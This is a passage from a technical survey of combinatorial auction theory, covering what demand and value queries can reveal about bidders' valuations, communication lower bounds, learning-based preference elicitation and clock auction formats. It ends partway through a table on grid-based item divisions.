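Other auction rules can avoid this problem. Paes Leme and Wong proved that whenever item-price equilibria exist, an auctioneer can find equilibrium prices with about m² queries, up to logarithmic factors. The auctioneer only needs to learn from each query the total number of units of each item that bidders want. Unlike the auction in Sherstyuk's example, their method can try lower prices after higher ones.

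However, the auctioneer can't work out from total demand who should get what, and may not even be able to tell that the prices are right. Suppose there are two items and three bidders, and each bidder values getting one or both items at 1. The only equilibrium price is 1 for each item, and at that price every bidder is indifferent between buying either item and buying nothing. All three may therefore ask for the same item, or for nothing, even though these prices clear the market.

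## What demand queries can and cannot find out, 2004 to 2009

Asking each bidder separately what they would buy reveals far more than total demand does. In *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (2003), Blum, Jackson and colleagues credited Nisan with a simple demonstration. One bidder has an additive valuation and the other can have any valuation. The auctioneer asks the additive bidder what each item is worth, quotes those values to the other bidder as prices, and sells that bidder whatever they want. The additive bidder gets the rest. The allocation is efficient because the second bidder weighs every bundle against what the first would lose by giving it up. With 30 items this takes 31 queries, although the second bidder's valuation contains more than a billion numbers.

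Blumrosen and Nisan studied what an auctioneer can find out with polynomially many demand queries. Most of their methods use item prices, which keeps every query short.

### Replacing one kind of query with another

Demand queries can replace value queries. To find how much item j adds to the value of a bundle S, the auctioneer makes the items in S free, prices every other item except j too high for the bidder to buy, and varies the price of j. The bidder takes j as long as it costs less than it adds. If values are whole numbers of t bits, the auctioneer can find the exact amount with t queries by halving the range of possible prices each time. The auctioneer can then find the value of any bundle by building it up one item at a time and summing the amounts, which takes at most mt demand queries when there are m items.

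Suppose a bidder values A at 3, B at 1 and the pair at 5. If B is priced too high to buy, the bidder buys A at any price below 3. If A is free, the bidder also buys B at any price below 2. The pair is therefore worth 3 + 2 = 5. For a bundle of 30 items with 20-bit values, this method takes 600 queries. If the auctioneer could set bundle prices, 20 queries would be enough, because it could vary the price of the whole bundle while pricing every other bundle too high to buy.

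Demand queries can therefore uncover everything about a valuation, if the auctioneer has time to ask about every bundle.

Replacing demand queries with value queries can be very slow. In an example by Blumrosen and Nisan, bidder 1 values every bundle at 2 per item, except for one hidden bundle of half the items, which is worth 2 more. Bidder 2 values every non-empty bundle at 2 per item plus 1. The only efficient allocation gives bidder 1 the hidden bundle and bidder 2 the rest. A single demand query at a price slightly above 2 per item finds the hidden bundle, because bidder 1 would lose money on any other purchase.

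A value query about any other bundle returns the expected 2 per item, without showing where the extra value is. In the worst case, the auctioneer has to ask about all the half-sized bundles but one, which takes 184,755 value queries with 20 items.

This can't happen with substitutes valuations, because the auctioneer can work out a bidder's demand from about m² value queries. The auctioneer starts with an empty bundle and repeatedly adds the item that raises the bidder's utility most, until no item raises it.

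Bidders might prefer to report only the utility of their best bundle, but this reveals nearly as much as naming the bundle. After the first report, the auctioneer raises the price of one item slightly and asks again. If the reported utility falls, the item belongs to every best bundle, and the auctioneer restores its old price. If the utility stays the same, the bidder has a best bundle without the item, and the auctioneer keeps the higher price. The auctioneer repeats this for each of the m items and knows a best bundle after m + 1 reports.

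### Solving the dual program by asking bidders

The dual of the linear program that tests for an item-price equilibrium has only n + m unknowns, the item prices pⱼ and the bidders' utilities uᵢ. But for every bidder i and every bundle, it has a constraint that the bundle give bidder i a utility of at most uᵢ. Nisan and Segal realised that demand queries make the program solvable anyway, and Blumrosen and Nisan extended the method to a wider family of programs.

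The auctioneer uses the ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm that closes in on the solution of a linear program:

1. The auctioneer starts with a region large enough to contain an optimal solution. The region is an ellipsoid, which is an ellipse in more than two dimensions. Its centre supplies a trial price for each item and a trial uᵢ for each bidder.
2. Each bidder names a favourite bundle at the trial prices, and the auctioneer finds out what the bundle is worth to them, if necessary with mt more demand queries.
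3. If a favourite bundle gives bidder i a utility above uᵢ, the trial breaks a constraint. The auctioneer cuts the region through its centre and discards the side on which every point breaks the same constraint.
4. If no favourite does, the trial meets all the constraints, and the auctioneer discards the side where the total of all the uᵢ and pⱼ is higher.
5. The auctioneer draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left and starts again from its centre.

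One demand query per bidder is enough to check all of that bidder's constraints, because if uᵢ is at least the bidder's utility from the favourite bundle, it is at least the utility from every other bundle. In the AB market, where bidder 1 values only the pair, at 3, suppose the trial prices are 1 each and u₁ is 0.5. Bidder 1 asks for the pair, which gives a utility of 1. This is more than u₁, so the trial values violate the constraint that u₁ and the two prices add up to at least 3. The auctioneer finds this constraint without listing bidder 1's others.

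Every step shrinks the region's volume by at least a factor that depends only on the number of unknowns, so the number of steps is polynomial in n, m and t. The auctioneer encounters only polynomially many constraints, each corresponding to a bidder and a bundle. Solving the original program for just those bundles gives the best fractional allocation.

For substitutes valuations, an item-price equilibrium always exists, so the optimal prices are equilibrium prices. The ellipsoid method finds them much faster than an auction that raises prices by a fixed increment. If every value doubles, an auction with $1 increments may take twice as long, while the ellipsoid method handles only one more bit per value.

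The fractional solution may still mix several allocations. Nisan and Segal pick one by tentatively giving the first item to each bidder in turn, solving the program again each time, and assigning the item to a bidder for whom the optimum doesn't fall. They repeat this for each remaining item. With 40 items and 10 bidders, this can require solving 400 linear programs. Paes Leme and Wong call the argument elegant but very inefficient, and their own method finds both prices and allocation with about nm + m³ value queries, up to logarithmic factors. *An Improved Cutting Plane Method for Convex Optimization, Convex-Concave Games* (2020) further sped up the search for prices when the auctioneer sees only total demand.

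The ellipsoid method is impractical as a public auction because its prices jump up and down for no reason a bidder can see. Blumrosen and Nisan say they are studying what demand queries can achieve and leave practical design aside. For substitutes, at least, demand queries find an exact equilibrium with little communication.

### Two bidders and a split that suits both

Supporting prices are unavoidable, and demand queries are the natural way to search for them. But Nisan and Segal (2004), in *Exponential Communication Inefficiency of Demand Queries*, found a problem for which an auctioneer who asks only demand queries needs exponentially more communication than one who can ask other questions.

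Two bidders have valuations of the kind used to prove the lower bound in bits. Bundles with fewer than half of the items are worth 0, those with more than half are worth 1, and each of the K bundles with exactly half may be worth either 0 or 1. Each of these K bundles defines an even split, in which bidder 1 gets the bundle and bidder 2 gets the rest. A bidder likes a split if their half is worth 1 to them.

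The auctioneer knows in advance that each bidder likes more than half of the K splits, so there must be at least one split that both like. Any such split yields a surplus of 2. Every other allocation yields at most 1, which the auctioneer could get without asking any questions by giving everything to bidder 1.

A split that suits both is easy to find by repeated halving:

1. The auctioneer writes down all K splits and cuts the list into two halves.
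2. Each bidder says how many splits they like in each half.
3. For each half, the auctioneer adds the two bidders' counts and subtracts the number of splits in it. The half with the larger result becomes the new list.
4. The auctioneer repeats this until one split is left.

The two counts for the full list add up to more than its length. The same must be true of at least one half, so it stays true after every cut. When only one split is left, the counts add up to more than 1, so both bidders like it.

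Suppose two bidders split four items, A to D, two each, and each of the six possible splits is named by what bidder 1 gets. Bidder 1 likes splits AB, AC, BC and BD, and bidder 2 likes splits AD, BC, BD and CD.

| Part of the list | Bidder 1 likes | Bidder 2 likes | Sum minus length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB, AC, AD | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **BC, BD, CD** | 2 | 3 | **2** |
| *Second cut:* **BC** | 1 | 1 | **1** |
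| *Second cut:* BD, CD | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The second cut is a tie, so the auctioneer can keep either part. Keeping BC ends the search.

Each round requires four counts of at most log₂ K bits each, and there are about log₂ K rounds, so the total is at most 4(log₂ K)² bits. Nisan and Segal point out that a shorter procedure exists, which uses at most 5.3 log₂ K bits. It comes from a theorem by Leslie Valiant about building circuits that compute a majority vote.

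In the worst case, an auctioneer who can ask only demand queries needs at least K/2 − 1 of them to do any better than giving everything to one bidder, even if the queries quote a separate price for every bundle.

| Items | Halving, at most | Demand queries, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 255 bits | 125 |
| 20 | 1,224 bits | 92,377 |
| 30 | 2,961 bits | 77,558,759 |
| 40 | 5,477 bits | 68,923,264,409 |

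With 20 items, answering 92,377 demand queries takes about 1.8 million bits, while halving takes about 1,200. Valiant's construction would reduce the 1,200 bits to 93.

The halving procedure reduces only the amount of communication. To answer its first question, a bidder has to know which of 184,756 splits they like, so the procedure would fail in an auction where bidders struggle to value even one bundle. A demand query is no easier in principle, since answering it also requires finding the best of all bundles, but a bidder can often answer it by looking at a few promising ones.

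### Why so many demand queries are necessary

A lower bound for demand queries has to cover every possible price list. *Optimization with Demand Oracles* (2011) remarks that such bounds are much harder to prove than bounds for value queries, because there are infinitely many price lists but only finitely many bundles to ask about. Nisan and Segal avoid this difficulty by imagining an opponent who answers for both bidders and chooses their valuations only at the end.

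For each bidder, the opponent keeps a list of splits the bidder might still like. Both lists start with all K splits. When the auctioneer queries a bidder, the opponent answers as if the bidder liked every split still on their list. If the answer is the bidder's half of a split on their list, the opponent crosses that split off the other bidder's list, so the two can never both like it. The opponent does the same with the split the auctioneer finally chooses. The opponent then fixes the valuations by letting each bidder like exactly the splits that remain on their list.

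Each query removes at most one split. After fewer than K/2 − 1 queries and the final choice, each list still contains more than half of the splits, as the problem requires. The auctioneer's choice is on at most one list, so the surplus is at most 1.

The opponent's earlier answers must also be true of the final valuations. Once a bidder has asked for a bundle worth 1, that bundle's split is no longer on the other bidder's list, and the opponent never has a reason to cross it off the first bidder's list. The bundle therefore keeps its value, and since other bundles can only have become less valuable after the bidder answered, it is still the best choice.

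Value queries don't help the auctioneer either. In this problem, the auctioneer can replace any value query with a demand query that prices the bundle in question at 0 and every other bundle at 1/2. The bidder asks for the free bundle exactly when it is worth 1.

The argument requires the auctioneer and bidders to fix a tie-breaking rule before each answer. Otherwise, bidders could use their choice among tied bundles to send other information. With 20 items, 431,910 bundles contain more than half of the items, and everyone knows that each of these bundles is worth 1 to both bidders. If all bundles are free, a bidder could answer with any of these and choose one to stand for a number, such as a count in the halving procedure. The auctioneer could then run that procedure while nominally asking only demand queries.

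### How typical the hard cases are

An opponent who makes up the valuations during the auction is a worst case, so Nisan and Segal also looked for random valuations that are hard on average. Each bidder likes K/2 + 1 splits, chosen at random except that exactly two splits suit both bidders. Any fixed improvement in expected surplus over giving everything to one bidder then takes on the order of K/log K demand queries on average.

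The proof relies on how little each answer reveals. Among the even splits, a bidder chooses the cheapest one they like at the given prices. Since a bidder likes about half of the splits, their choice is almost certainly among the few dozen cheapest, and the answer reveals nothing about the thousands that cost more. With 20 items, the proof allows the auctioneer to learn about 36 splits from each query, but two good splits among 184,756 are still very hard to find.

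These random valuations are unusual because, apart from the two good splits, bidder 1 likes exactly the splits that bidder 2 dislikes. If each bidder instead likes K/2 + 1 splits chosen independently of the other's, the problem becomes trivial. Each split suits both bidders with a probability of at least about 1/4, so an auctioneer who tries splits one at a time and asks both bidders about each will find one that suits both after about eight queries on average, however many items there are.

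The problem also becomes easy if each bidder likes at least two thirds of the splits and the auctioneer picks splits at random. At least a third of the splits then suit both bidders, so the auctioneer needs at most six queries on average, for any valuations that meet this condition. Without randomness, the worst case still takes at least K/3 queries, which grows exponentially with the number of items and exceeds 61,000 for 20 items. Only evidence from real bidders can show whether they are ever as opposed as the hard cases require, and Nisan and Segal left open the possibility that demand queries do well on realistic valuations.

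### Prices that everyone knows in advance

The theorem that every efficient procedure reveals supporting prices still holds here. When the halving procedure ends, an outsider knows that both bidders like the chosen split. This is enough to find supporting prices, which are 1 for any bundle with at least half of the items and 0 for any smaller bundle. At these prices, each bidder gets a utility of zero from their own half and can't do better with any other bundle. The seller earns 2 from an even split and 1 from any other sale of all the items.

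But these prices are the same whatever the bidders' valuations are, so the auctioneer could have written them down before the auction began. The auctioneer still needs to find a split that suits both bidders. The supporting prices do little to narrow that search, because at those prices each bidder is indifferent between all the splits they like, and between those and buying nothing.

Verifying an efficient allocation is easier than finding one. With 20 items, an announcer who knows the valuations can name a good split in 18 bits, and each bidder only has to confirm that they like their half. In general, supporting prices prove efficiency with as little communication as any other proof, so demand queries are enough for verification. Without an announcer, the auctioneer has to search for an efficient allocation, and searching with demand queries can be exponentially slow.

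### When item prices hide a bundle

The splitting problem defeats item prices and bundle prices alike. Other problems separate the two.

Many bidders could describe their valuations by listing a few bundles and a value for each. Any other bundle is worth as much as the most valuable listed bundle inside it. Researchers call this the XOR language because the bidder wants only one of the listed bundles and would pay nothing extra for a second.

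Blum and colleagues constructed an example in which two bidders each have a short list of acceptable bundles that the auctioneer can't discover by quoting item prices. The items form a square grid. One bidder accepts any complete row, and the other accepts any complete column. Every row crosses every column, so the auctioneer can't satisfy both bidders with a row and a column. A coin toss for each item then divides the grid into heads and tails. The row bidder also accepts the bundle of all heads, and the column bidder also accepts the bundle of all tails. The auctioneer can now satisfy both, but in all likelihood only by finding out how the coins fell.

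At item prices, the row bidder asks for the heads only if they cost no more than the cheapest row. On average the heads cost half as much as all the rows together, so this almost never happens, whatever the prices. In a 30 by 30 grid, each bidder's list has only 31 bundles, and the auctioneer knows all the rows and columns from the start. The auctioneer still needs more than 17 million queries on average, even if value queries are also allowed.

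With bundle prices, one query is enough. The auctioneer adds a surcharge of 1 to every bundle that contains a complete row and charges a tiny amount for each item. The row bidder then gains nothing from a row and asks for exactly the heads.

### Guessing valuations and testing them with prices

An auctioneer who doesn't know about the rows and columns can still manage with bundle prices. Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, adapted methods from learning theory, where an algorithm identifies an unknown function by testing guesses and correcting them:

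1. The auctioneer keeps a guess at each bidder's list of bundles, which is empty at first.
2. The auctioneer works out the best allocation for the guessed valuations, with bundle prices that support it, and offers each bidder their bundle at those prices.
3. If every bidder accepts, the auction ends.
4. If a bidder prefers another bundle, the guess must be wrong about the offered bundle or the preferred one. The auctioneer asks for the value of both.
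5. Starting from a bundle with a wrong guess, the auctioneer removes items one at a time and puts an item back if the value drops without it. What remains is a bundle on the bidder's list, and the auctioneer adds it to the guess.

When everyone accepts, each bidder gets a best bundle at the prices, and the auctioneer has made sure that no other allocation earns more. This is an equilibrium for the true valuations, so the allocation is efficient even if the guesses are incomplete.

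In the AB market, the auctioneer first offers each bidder nothing and sets all prices to zero. Bidder 1 asks for AB instead, and bidder 2 asks for A, for example. The auctioneer learns that AB is worth 3 to bidder 1 and A is worth 2 to bidder 2. The second offer gives AB to bidder 1 for 3 and nothing to bidder 2. Bidder 2's price is 2 for A or AB but zero for B, because the auctioneer's guess of bidder 2's values does not yet include B. Bidder 2 asks for B, and the auctioneer learns that it is also worth 2. The third offer raises bidder 2's price for B to 2, and both bidders accept.

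Every failed offer adds at least one bundle to the guesses. For the 30-by-30 grid, with 62 listed bundles in all, the auctioneer makes at most 63 offers and asks fewer than 56,000 value queries. Each bundle's price is set as in iBundle, but using its guessed value: that value minus a fixed amount, and never less than zero. The auctioneer can therefore send all the prices as the guessed list and one more number.

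This is consistent with Nisan and Segal's lower bound, because the amount of communication depends on the length of the bidders' lists, and some valuations need exponentially long ones. A bidder with a short list could simply send it, but Lahaie and Parkes see an advantage in their method because bidders only answer questions and never have to write their valuations in the auctioneer's language, and because the auction may end before they have revealed everything.

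### Languages for values and prices

The method works with any language for which a suitable learning algorithm exists, and the choice of language can greatly affect the length of a valuation's description. One alternative describes a valuation as a polynomial, which assigns positive or negative amounts to certain combinations of items. The value of a bundle is the sum of the amounts for all the combinations it contains. The table shows the length of three descriptions with 20 items.

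| Valuation | Listed bundles (XOR) | Terms in the polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Every item is worth 1 | 1,048,575 | 20 |
| Any non-empty bundle is worth 1 | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| Any bundle with at least 10 items is worth 1 | 184,756 | 616,666 |

In a third language, a bidder states how many items they need and from which set. This language describes the last valuation in one line, and Lahaie and Parkes show that the auctioneer can learn it with demand queries alone. In *A Modular Framework for Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2008), the auctioneer can use a different language for each bidder, while all bidders answer the same two kinds of question.

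Bundle prices need a language too, since a price for every bundle is a kind of valuation. Blumrosen and Nisan observed that auctions with bundle prices had mostly ignored this. Without a special language, an auctioneer has to list every bundle that costs more than all the smaller bundles inside it. This is the XOR language again, which needs 2^m − 1 entries to express a price of 1 per item for m items.

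If the length of the price list counts as communication, queries with item prices can require exponentially less communication than queries with bundle prices. Suppose two bidders value every item at 3, and each has one special bundle with a bonus of 0, 1 or 2. At item prices slightly above 3, a bidder asks for the special bundle if it has a bonus and for nothing otherwise. If both bidders name a bundle, and the two bundles don't together contain every item exactly once, a few more queries show whose bonus is larger.

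With listed bundle prices, the total length of the queries must grow exponentially in √m. The proof shows that short price lists would yield a small three-layer circuit that computes whether more than half of its inputs are on. Johan Håstad had proved in 1986 that any three-layer circuit that does this must be exponentially large. Blumrosen and Nisan believed that a more elementary proof exists but couldn't find one. The journal version, *On the computational power of demand queries* (2009), presents the comparison as one of its main results.

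The result led Blumrosen and Nisan to doubt whether auctions like iBundle are practical, and they saw it as a justification for hybrid formats that combine item prices with bids on bundles. Their own example and the grid both support such formats. A charge per item reveals the special bundles in their example, and adding surcharges on the rows reveals the heads in the grid, so a language that allows both kinds of charge can handle either problem.

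### Finding an equilibrium without learning the valuations

An auctioneer can find an equilibrium for substitutes with few queries, even though substitutes valuations are hard to learn. *Learning Valuation Functions* (2011) proved that polynomially many value queries can't estimate every substitutes valuation to within a factor much smaller than √m. Demand queries wouldn't help, since value queries can replace them when items are substitutes.

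Goldberg, Lock and Marmolejo-Cossío (2020), in *Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries*, found a similar contrast in auctions with several units of each item. The Bank of England has used such an auction since 2011 to lend to commercial banks. Each bidder describes their demand with a list of bids. Each bid names a price for each of the m goods, and the bidder receives the good whose auction price is furthest below the price named, or nothing if every good costs more than its named price. The auctioneer can recover a list of B bids, with no price above M, using about mB log M demand queries, by locating one bid at a time and subtracting its purchases from later answers.

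However, to describe all demands of the substitutes type, the language also needs negative bids, which cancel purchases made through other bids. Negative bids placed around a small region of prices can change demand inside it without changing demand elsewhere. An auctioneer who never tries prices in that region can't detect the change, and for a fixed number of goods, the number of queries needed to learn the list grows as B^m. An equilibrium depends on demand at the prices that clear the market, so the auctioneer can leave most such regions unexplored.

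The gap between the number of queries needed to allocate items and the number needed to learn valuations can be just as large without substitutes. In another example by Blum and colleagues, each of two bidders values a bundle at 1 if it has at least a certain number of items, except for one bundle of exactly that size, which is worth nothing. With 20 items, identifying the exceptional bundle can take at least 167,960 value queries. But an auctioneer can find the best allocation with nine value queries, by determining how many items the first bidder needs and then trying two suitable bundles.

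### The search for a universal kind of query

Nisan and Segal ended their 2004 paper by asking whether there is a limited class of queries that can be used alone without ever making the search for an efficient allocation exponentially longer. Demand queries meet this standard for verifying that an allocation is efficient, but not for finding one.

Tuomas Sandholm and Craig Boutilier had studied rank queries, which ask for a bidder's favourite bundle, second favourite and so on down to any chosen place. These do much better on the splitting problem. An auctioneer can find where the liked splits end and the others begin in a bidder's ranking, and work out from that the counts that the halving procedure needs. The total is at most 4(log₂ K)³ queries. But rank queries can fail completely in an auction of one item, because every bidder ranks having the item above not having it, so the auctioneer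 cannot learn from the rankings who values it most.

Since then, no one seems to have found a universal class or proved that none exists. Even for simple markets, the power of demand queries is not fully known. Nisan (2019), in *The Demand Query Model for Bipartite Matching*, studies how to pair n participants on one side with n on the other when only some pairs are acceptable. On the order of n^1.5 demand queries are enough, and the paper's main open problem is whether fewer would suffice.

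Nisan and Segal conclude that if there is no universal class of queries, a practical auction has to suit the valuations its designer expects. A designer who expects substitutes can rely on item prices, but one who expects short lists of bundles needs bundle prices. For the splitting problem, the right question to ask a bidder is how many of these splits they like.

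## Clock auctions with rising item prices, 2003 to 2010

Spectrum regulators have to choose an auction format without knowing which valuations to expect. The FCC's *Combinatorial Bidding Conference* (2003) brought auction experts and FCC staff together in Queenstown, Maryland, to look for the best practical way to run large auctions with bids on bundles. Blumrosen and Nisan describe a debate there between simplicity and expressive prices. David Porter, Stephen Rassenti and Vernon Smith wanted a clock auction, in which each item has a single price that rises during the auction. Lawrence Ausubel, Peter Cramton and Paul Milgrom were willing to accept more complex prices to improve efficiency.

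Supporters of simple auctions argue that bidders can read a short price list at a glance, and that the auction runs faster and can handle more items. The other side did not dispute these advantages. In his slides for the conference, *Clock Auctions, Proxy Auctions, and Possible Hybrids*, Ausubel (2003) called the clock relatively simple for bidders and its prices highly usable. But he did not expect it to be efficient with only item prices, so he proposed adding a second stage.

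### The single-stage clock auction

Porter and colleagues published their auction in 2003. Bichler (2017), in *The Combinatorial Clock Auction Formats*, gives the rules as follows:

1. Every item's price starts at zero or at a reserve price.
2. In each round, bidders name one or more bundles that they offer to buy at the current prices.
3. If two or more bidders ask for an item, its price rises by a fixed increment, and a new round begins.
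4. If no item has more than one taker and every item has one, the auction ends and the bidders get what they asked for.
5. If no item has more than one taker but some item has none, the auctioneer looks at all the bids since the start and picks the compatible ones with the highest total.
6. If this choice leaves out someone who is still bidding at the current prices, the prices of the items in that person's bid rise by the increment and the auction continues. Otherwise it ends, and the winners pay what they bid.

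In Bichler's version, each bidder can win at most one of their bids. Each bid wins either its whole bundle or nothing, so a bidder who needs a pair of items can't end up with only one of them. The auctioneer has to solve the hard problem of combining bids only in step 5, whereas iBundle requires it in every round.

Kagel, Lien and Milgrom (2010) point out two differences from the price adjustment in economics textbooks. Each answer commits the bidder to buy, and a losing bid can win later. In their example, one bidder offers 5 for A, another offers 5 for B, and a third offers 11 for both. The third bidder is winning until the second raises the offer for B to 7. The old offer of 5 for A then becomes a winning bid, because the two separate offers total 12, which is more than 11.

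Kagel and colleagues tested a variant in which the auctioneer picks provisional winners after every round and tells them they are winning. In this variant, an item's price also rises if a provisional winner holds it and someone else makes a new bid that includes it (Munro and Rassenti 2011, *Combinatorial Clock Auctions*).

### The AB market on the clock

No item prices can clear the AB market, where bidder 1 values the pair at 3 and either item alone at 0, and bidder 2 values any non-empty bundle at 2. The table shows the auction under Bichler's rules with an increment of 1, if each bidder names one best bundle per round and keeps bidding until the bundle's price exceeds the bidder's value for it. Bidder 2 asks for the cheaper item, or for A if the prices are equal.

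| Round | Price of A | Price of B | Bidder 1 asks for | Bidder 2 asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | AB | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | AB | B |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | AB | A |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | AB | B |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | Nothing | A |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | Nothing | B |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | Nothing | Nothing |

In round 5, no two bidders demand the same item. If only the latest demands counted, the auction would stop there, with A going to bidder 2 and B unsold. The surplus would be 2 out of a possible 3.

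The final calculation corrects this. Bidder 1 offered 3 for the pair in round 4, which beats bidder 2's offer of 2 for A. Bidder 2 is still bidding, so the prices keep rising until it drops out in round 7. Bidder 1 then gets the pair for 3, and the allocation is efficient.

The final item prices are not equilibrium prices in either case. At 2 each, B is unsold despite its positive price. At 3 each, the pair costs 6, and bidder 1 would not buy it. The auctioneer finds the efficient allocation from a bundle bid made at earlier prices.

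But whether the repair works depends partly on luck. If bidder 1 had valued A alone at 1.90, every answer in the table would have been the same. In round 3, for example, bidder 1 would still have chosen the pair, which gives a utility of 1, over A alone, which would have given 0.90. The auctioneer would again have sold the pair to bidder 1, for a surplus of 3, although giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 would have yielded 3.90.

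### Adding a sealed stage

In the format that Ausubel presented, the clock is only the first of two stages. It was joint work with Cramton and Milgrom:

1. **Clock stage.** The auctioneer raises item prices and bidders state the quantities they want, until supply and demand roughly match.
2. **Proxy stage.** Each bidder has one chance to enter values for bundles in a proxy auction. All bids from the clock stage still count, and each bidder can win only one bid.

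The clock prices help bidders decide which bundles are worth valuing for the second stage. The second stage makes up for the limits of item prices and, in Ausubel's view, reduces opportunities for collusion, because the allocation is not yet final when the clock stage ends.

Ausubel also wanted to give bidders more freedom during the clock stage. If just enough bidders want an item and the price of a complementary item rises, one of them may want to drop both. Forbidding this would keep the first item sold, but the bidder might have to buy it without its complement. Ausubel would let the bidder drop both, even though many items might then be unsold when the clock stage ended. The French electricity company EDF already sold generating capacity under such a rule, and unsold capacity mattered little because it held auctions frequently. In the new format, the proxy stage could sell the leftover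 items.

He also argued that a clock would be faster than the FCC's simultaneous ascending auction and harder to manipulate. Bidders in a clock auction see total demand but not who is bidding for what, so they can't use bids to propose a division of the licences or to punish a rival. Similar licences can share one clock. The FCC had proposed to sell 90 megahertz of spectrum as five blocks of 30, 20, 20, 10 and 10. Ausubel suggested 9 or 18 equal blocks per region, so that bidders could decide how much to buy.

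Clock auctions need an activity rule, because bidders might otherwise hide their interest until the end and learn from others without revealing anything. Ausubel derived one from the assumption that bidders choose what they like best. If a bidder chooses bundle S at prices p and later chooses T at prices q, then

v(S) − p(S) ≥ v(T) − p(T) and v(T) − q(T) ≥ v(S) − q(S).

Adding the two inequalities removes the values and leaves

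q(T) − p(T) ≤ q(S) − p(S).

A bidder may switch to a new bundle only if its price has risen by no more than the old bundle's price. If A's price rises from 1 to 4 and B's from 1 to 2, a bidder who wanted A may switch to B, but a bidder who wanted B may not switch to A. The rule never stops a bidder who bids truthfully on a fixed valuation. A looser version applies in the proxy stage, where bidders may need to correct earlier choices.

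Regulators in several countries later adopted a two-stage version for spectrum auctions. Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf, in *Efficiency, Auctioneer Revenue, and Bidding Behavior in the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, describe its aims as high efficiency and an incentive to bid truthfully. This version replaces the proxy stage with a supplementary round in which each bidder submits sealed bids for many bundles at once. The auctioneer then chooses the best combination of bids from both stages. Winners usually pay less than they bid, because the auction rules set their payments close to the VCG payments, but high enough that no group of losing bids would have brought in more.

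Activity rules link the two stages by limiting a bidder's sealed bids according to its earlier choices. A bidder who chose A alone when B cost 2 has indicated that adding B is worth at most 2. A rule based on that choice caps the bidder's sealed bid for AB at 2 more than its bid for A.

If bidder 1 in the AB market values A at 1.90, the clock bids never reveal it, but bidder 1 can reveal it by bidding on A alone in the sealed round. This works only if bidder 1 thinks to bid on a bundle that was never its best choice at any price on the clock.

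### Why rising item prices miss information

The auctioneer in the AB market might have learned more by raising the prices in a different order. Blumrosen and Nisan proved that no order always works. Nisan, in *The Power and Limitations of Item Price Combinatorial Auctions*, had already presented the central example at the FCC conference:

| Bidder | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α | β | 2 |
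| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The auctioneer knows everything except α and β, which are both between 0 and 1. Giving both items to one bidder yields 2, while giving one item to each yields 2 plus bidder 1's value for the item they get. The auctioneer therefore needs to know whether α or β is larger.

The prices may rise in any order and by any increments, and may depend on all earlier answers. Bidders truthfully name their best bundles, and the auctioneer can use the whole record to choose an allocation. The proof has three steps:

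1. Bidder 1 prefers A alone to the pair only if α − p(A) ≥ 2 − p(A) − p(B), which means that p(B) ≥ 2 − α. Since α is below 1, the price of B must be above 1.
2. So the auctioneer can't learn anything about α until B costs more than 1. In the same way, the auctioneer can't learn anything about β until A costs more than 1.
3. Once B costs more than 1, bidder 1 will never again ask for B alone, because β is below 1 and the price can't fall. If the auctioneer has learned something about α, it is therefore too late to learn anything about β, and vice versa.

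A single rising path of prices can reveal α or β but not both, so no auction of this kind always finds the efficient allocation. Personalised item prices don't help, because the missing information is all about one bidder. A hint about the right way to raise the prices doesn't help either, because the auctioneer still learns only one of the two values. Blumrosen and Nisan add that similar arguments apply to auctions in which prices only fall.

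The problem would be easy if prices could fall as well as rise, because demand queries with item prices in any order can reveal a bidder's whole valuation.

The failure reduces expected surplus only slightly in this example if α and β are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best rising auction reveals β and gives bidder 1 B if β is at least 1/2 and A otherwise. Its expected surplus is 2.625, about 1.6 per cent less than the 2.667 that an auctioneer who knew both values would achieve. Blumrosen and Nisan expect losses to grow with the number of items, and their stronger theorems show how large the losses can be in the worst case.

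### Why anonymous bundle prices miss it too

At the 2003 conference, Nisan listed as an open question whether an auction with rising anonymous prices could always be efficient, as iBundle and the proxy auction are with personalised bundle prices. The 2010 article answers the question with four items, A to D, and two bidders:

| Bidder | Worth 2 | Worth less than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AC, BD | CD, worth α |
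| 2 | AB, CD | BD, worth β |

Any other bundle is worth as much as the most valuable listed bundle it contains. Each of bidder 1's favourite bundles shares an item with each of bidder 2's, so only one bidder can get a value of 2. If α is larger than β, the best allocation gives CD to bidder 1 and AB to bidder 2, for a surplus of 2 + α. If β is larger, it gives AC to bidder 1 and BD to bidder 2, for a surplus of 2 + β.

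Bidder 1 will not ask for CD while BD costs less than 1, because BD would give a utility of more than 1. To learn about α, the auctioneer must therefore raise the price of BD above 1. But bidder 2 sees the same price and will then never ask for BD, which is worth only β to them. Learning about β requires raising the price of CD above 1, which prevents the auctioneer from learning about α in the same way. With personalised prices, the auctioneer could raise the price of BD for bidder 1 while keeping it low for bidder 2.

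### How much surplus a rising path can lose

In the two-item example, a second rising path would be enough to find the missing value. Extra paths had solved a similar problem before. According to Gul and Stacchetti, as Blumrosen and Nisan recount, one rising path of item prices can't determine the VCG payments even when all bidders have substitutes valuations. Ausubel then found a way to determine the payments with n + 1 paths for n bidders.

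A few extra paths are not enough to guarantee efficiency when valuations are unrestricted. Suppose bidder 1 values any bundle of more than half the items at 2, one hidden bundle of exactly half the items at slightly less than 1, and every other bundle at 0. Bidder 2 values any bundle of at least half the items at 2. The efficient allocation gives the hidden bundle to bidder 1 and the rest to bidder 2, for a surplus of almost 3.

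Adding any item to the hidden bundle would raise its value to bidder 1 from just under 1 to 2, so bidder 1 asks for exactly that bundle only if every item outside it costs more than 1. Because prices only rise, any other half-sized bundle then contains an item that costs more than the bundle could be worth, so each rising path can test only one half-sized bundle. With 20 items, the auctioneer may need 184,755 paths to find the hidden bundle. An auctioneer who doesn't find it can't guarantee more than about two thirds of the best possible surplus.

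With more bidders, a single path can lose nearly everything. Blumrosen and Nisan arrange n² items in a square grid, where n is a prime number and also the number of bidders. They then divide the items into n bundles in n different ways, so that any two bundles from different divisions share an item. With nine items numbered 1 to 9, the three divisions could be:

| Division | First bundle | Second bundle | Third bundle |
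|---|---|---|---|
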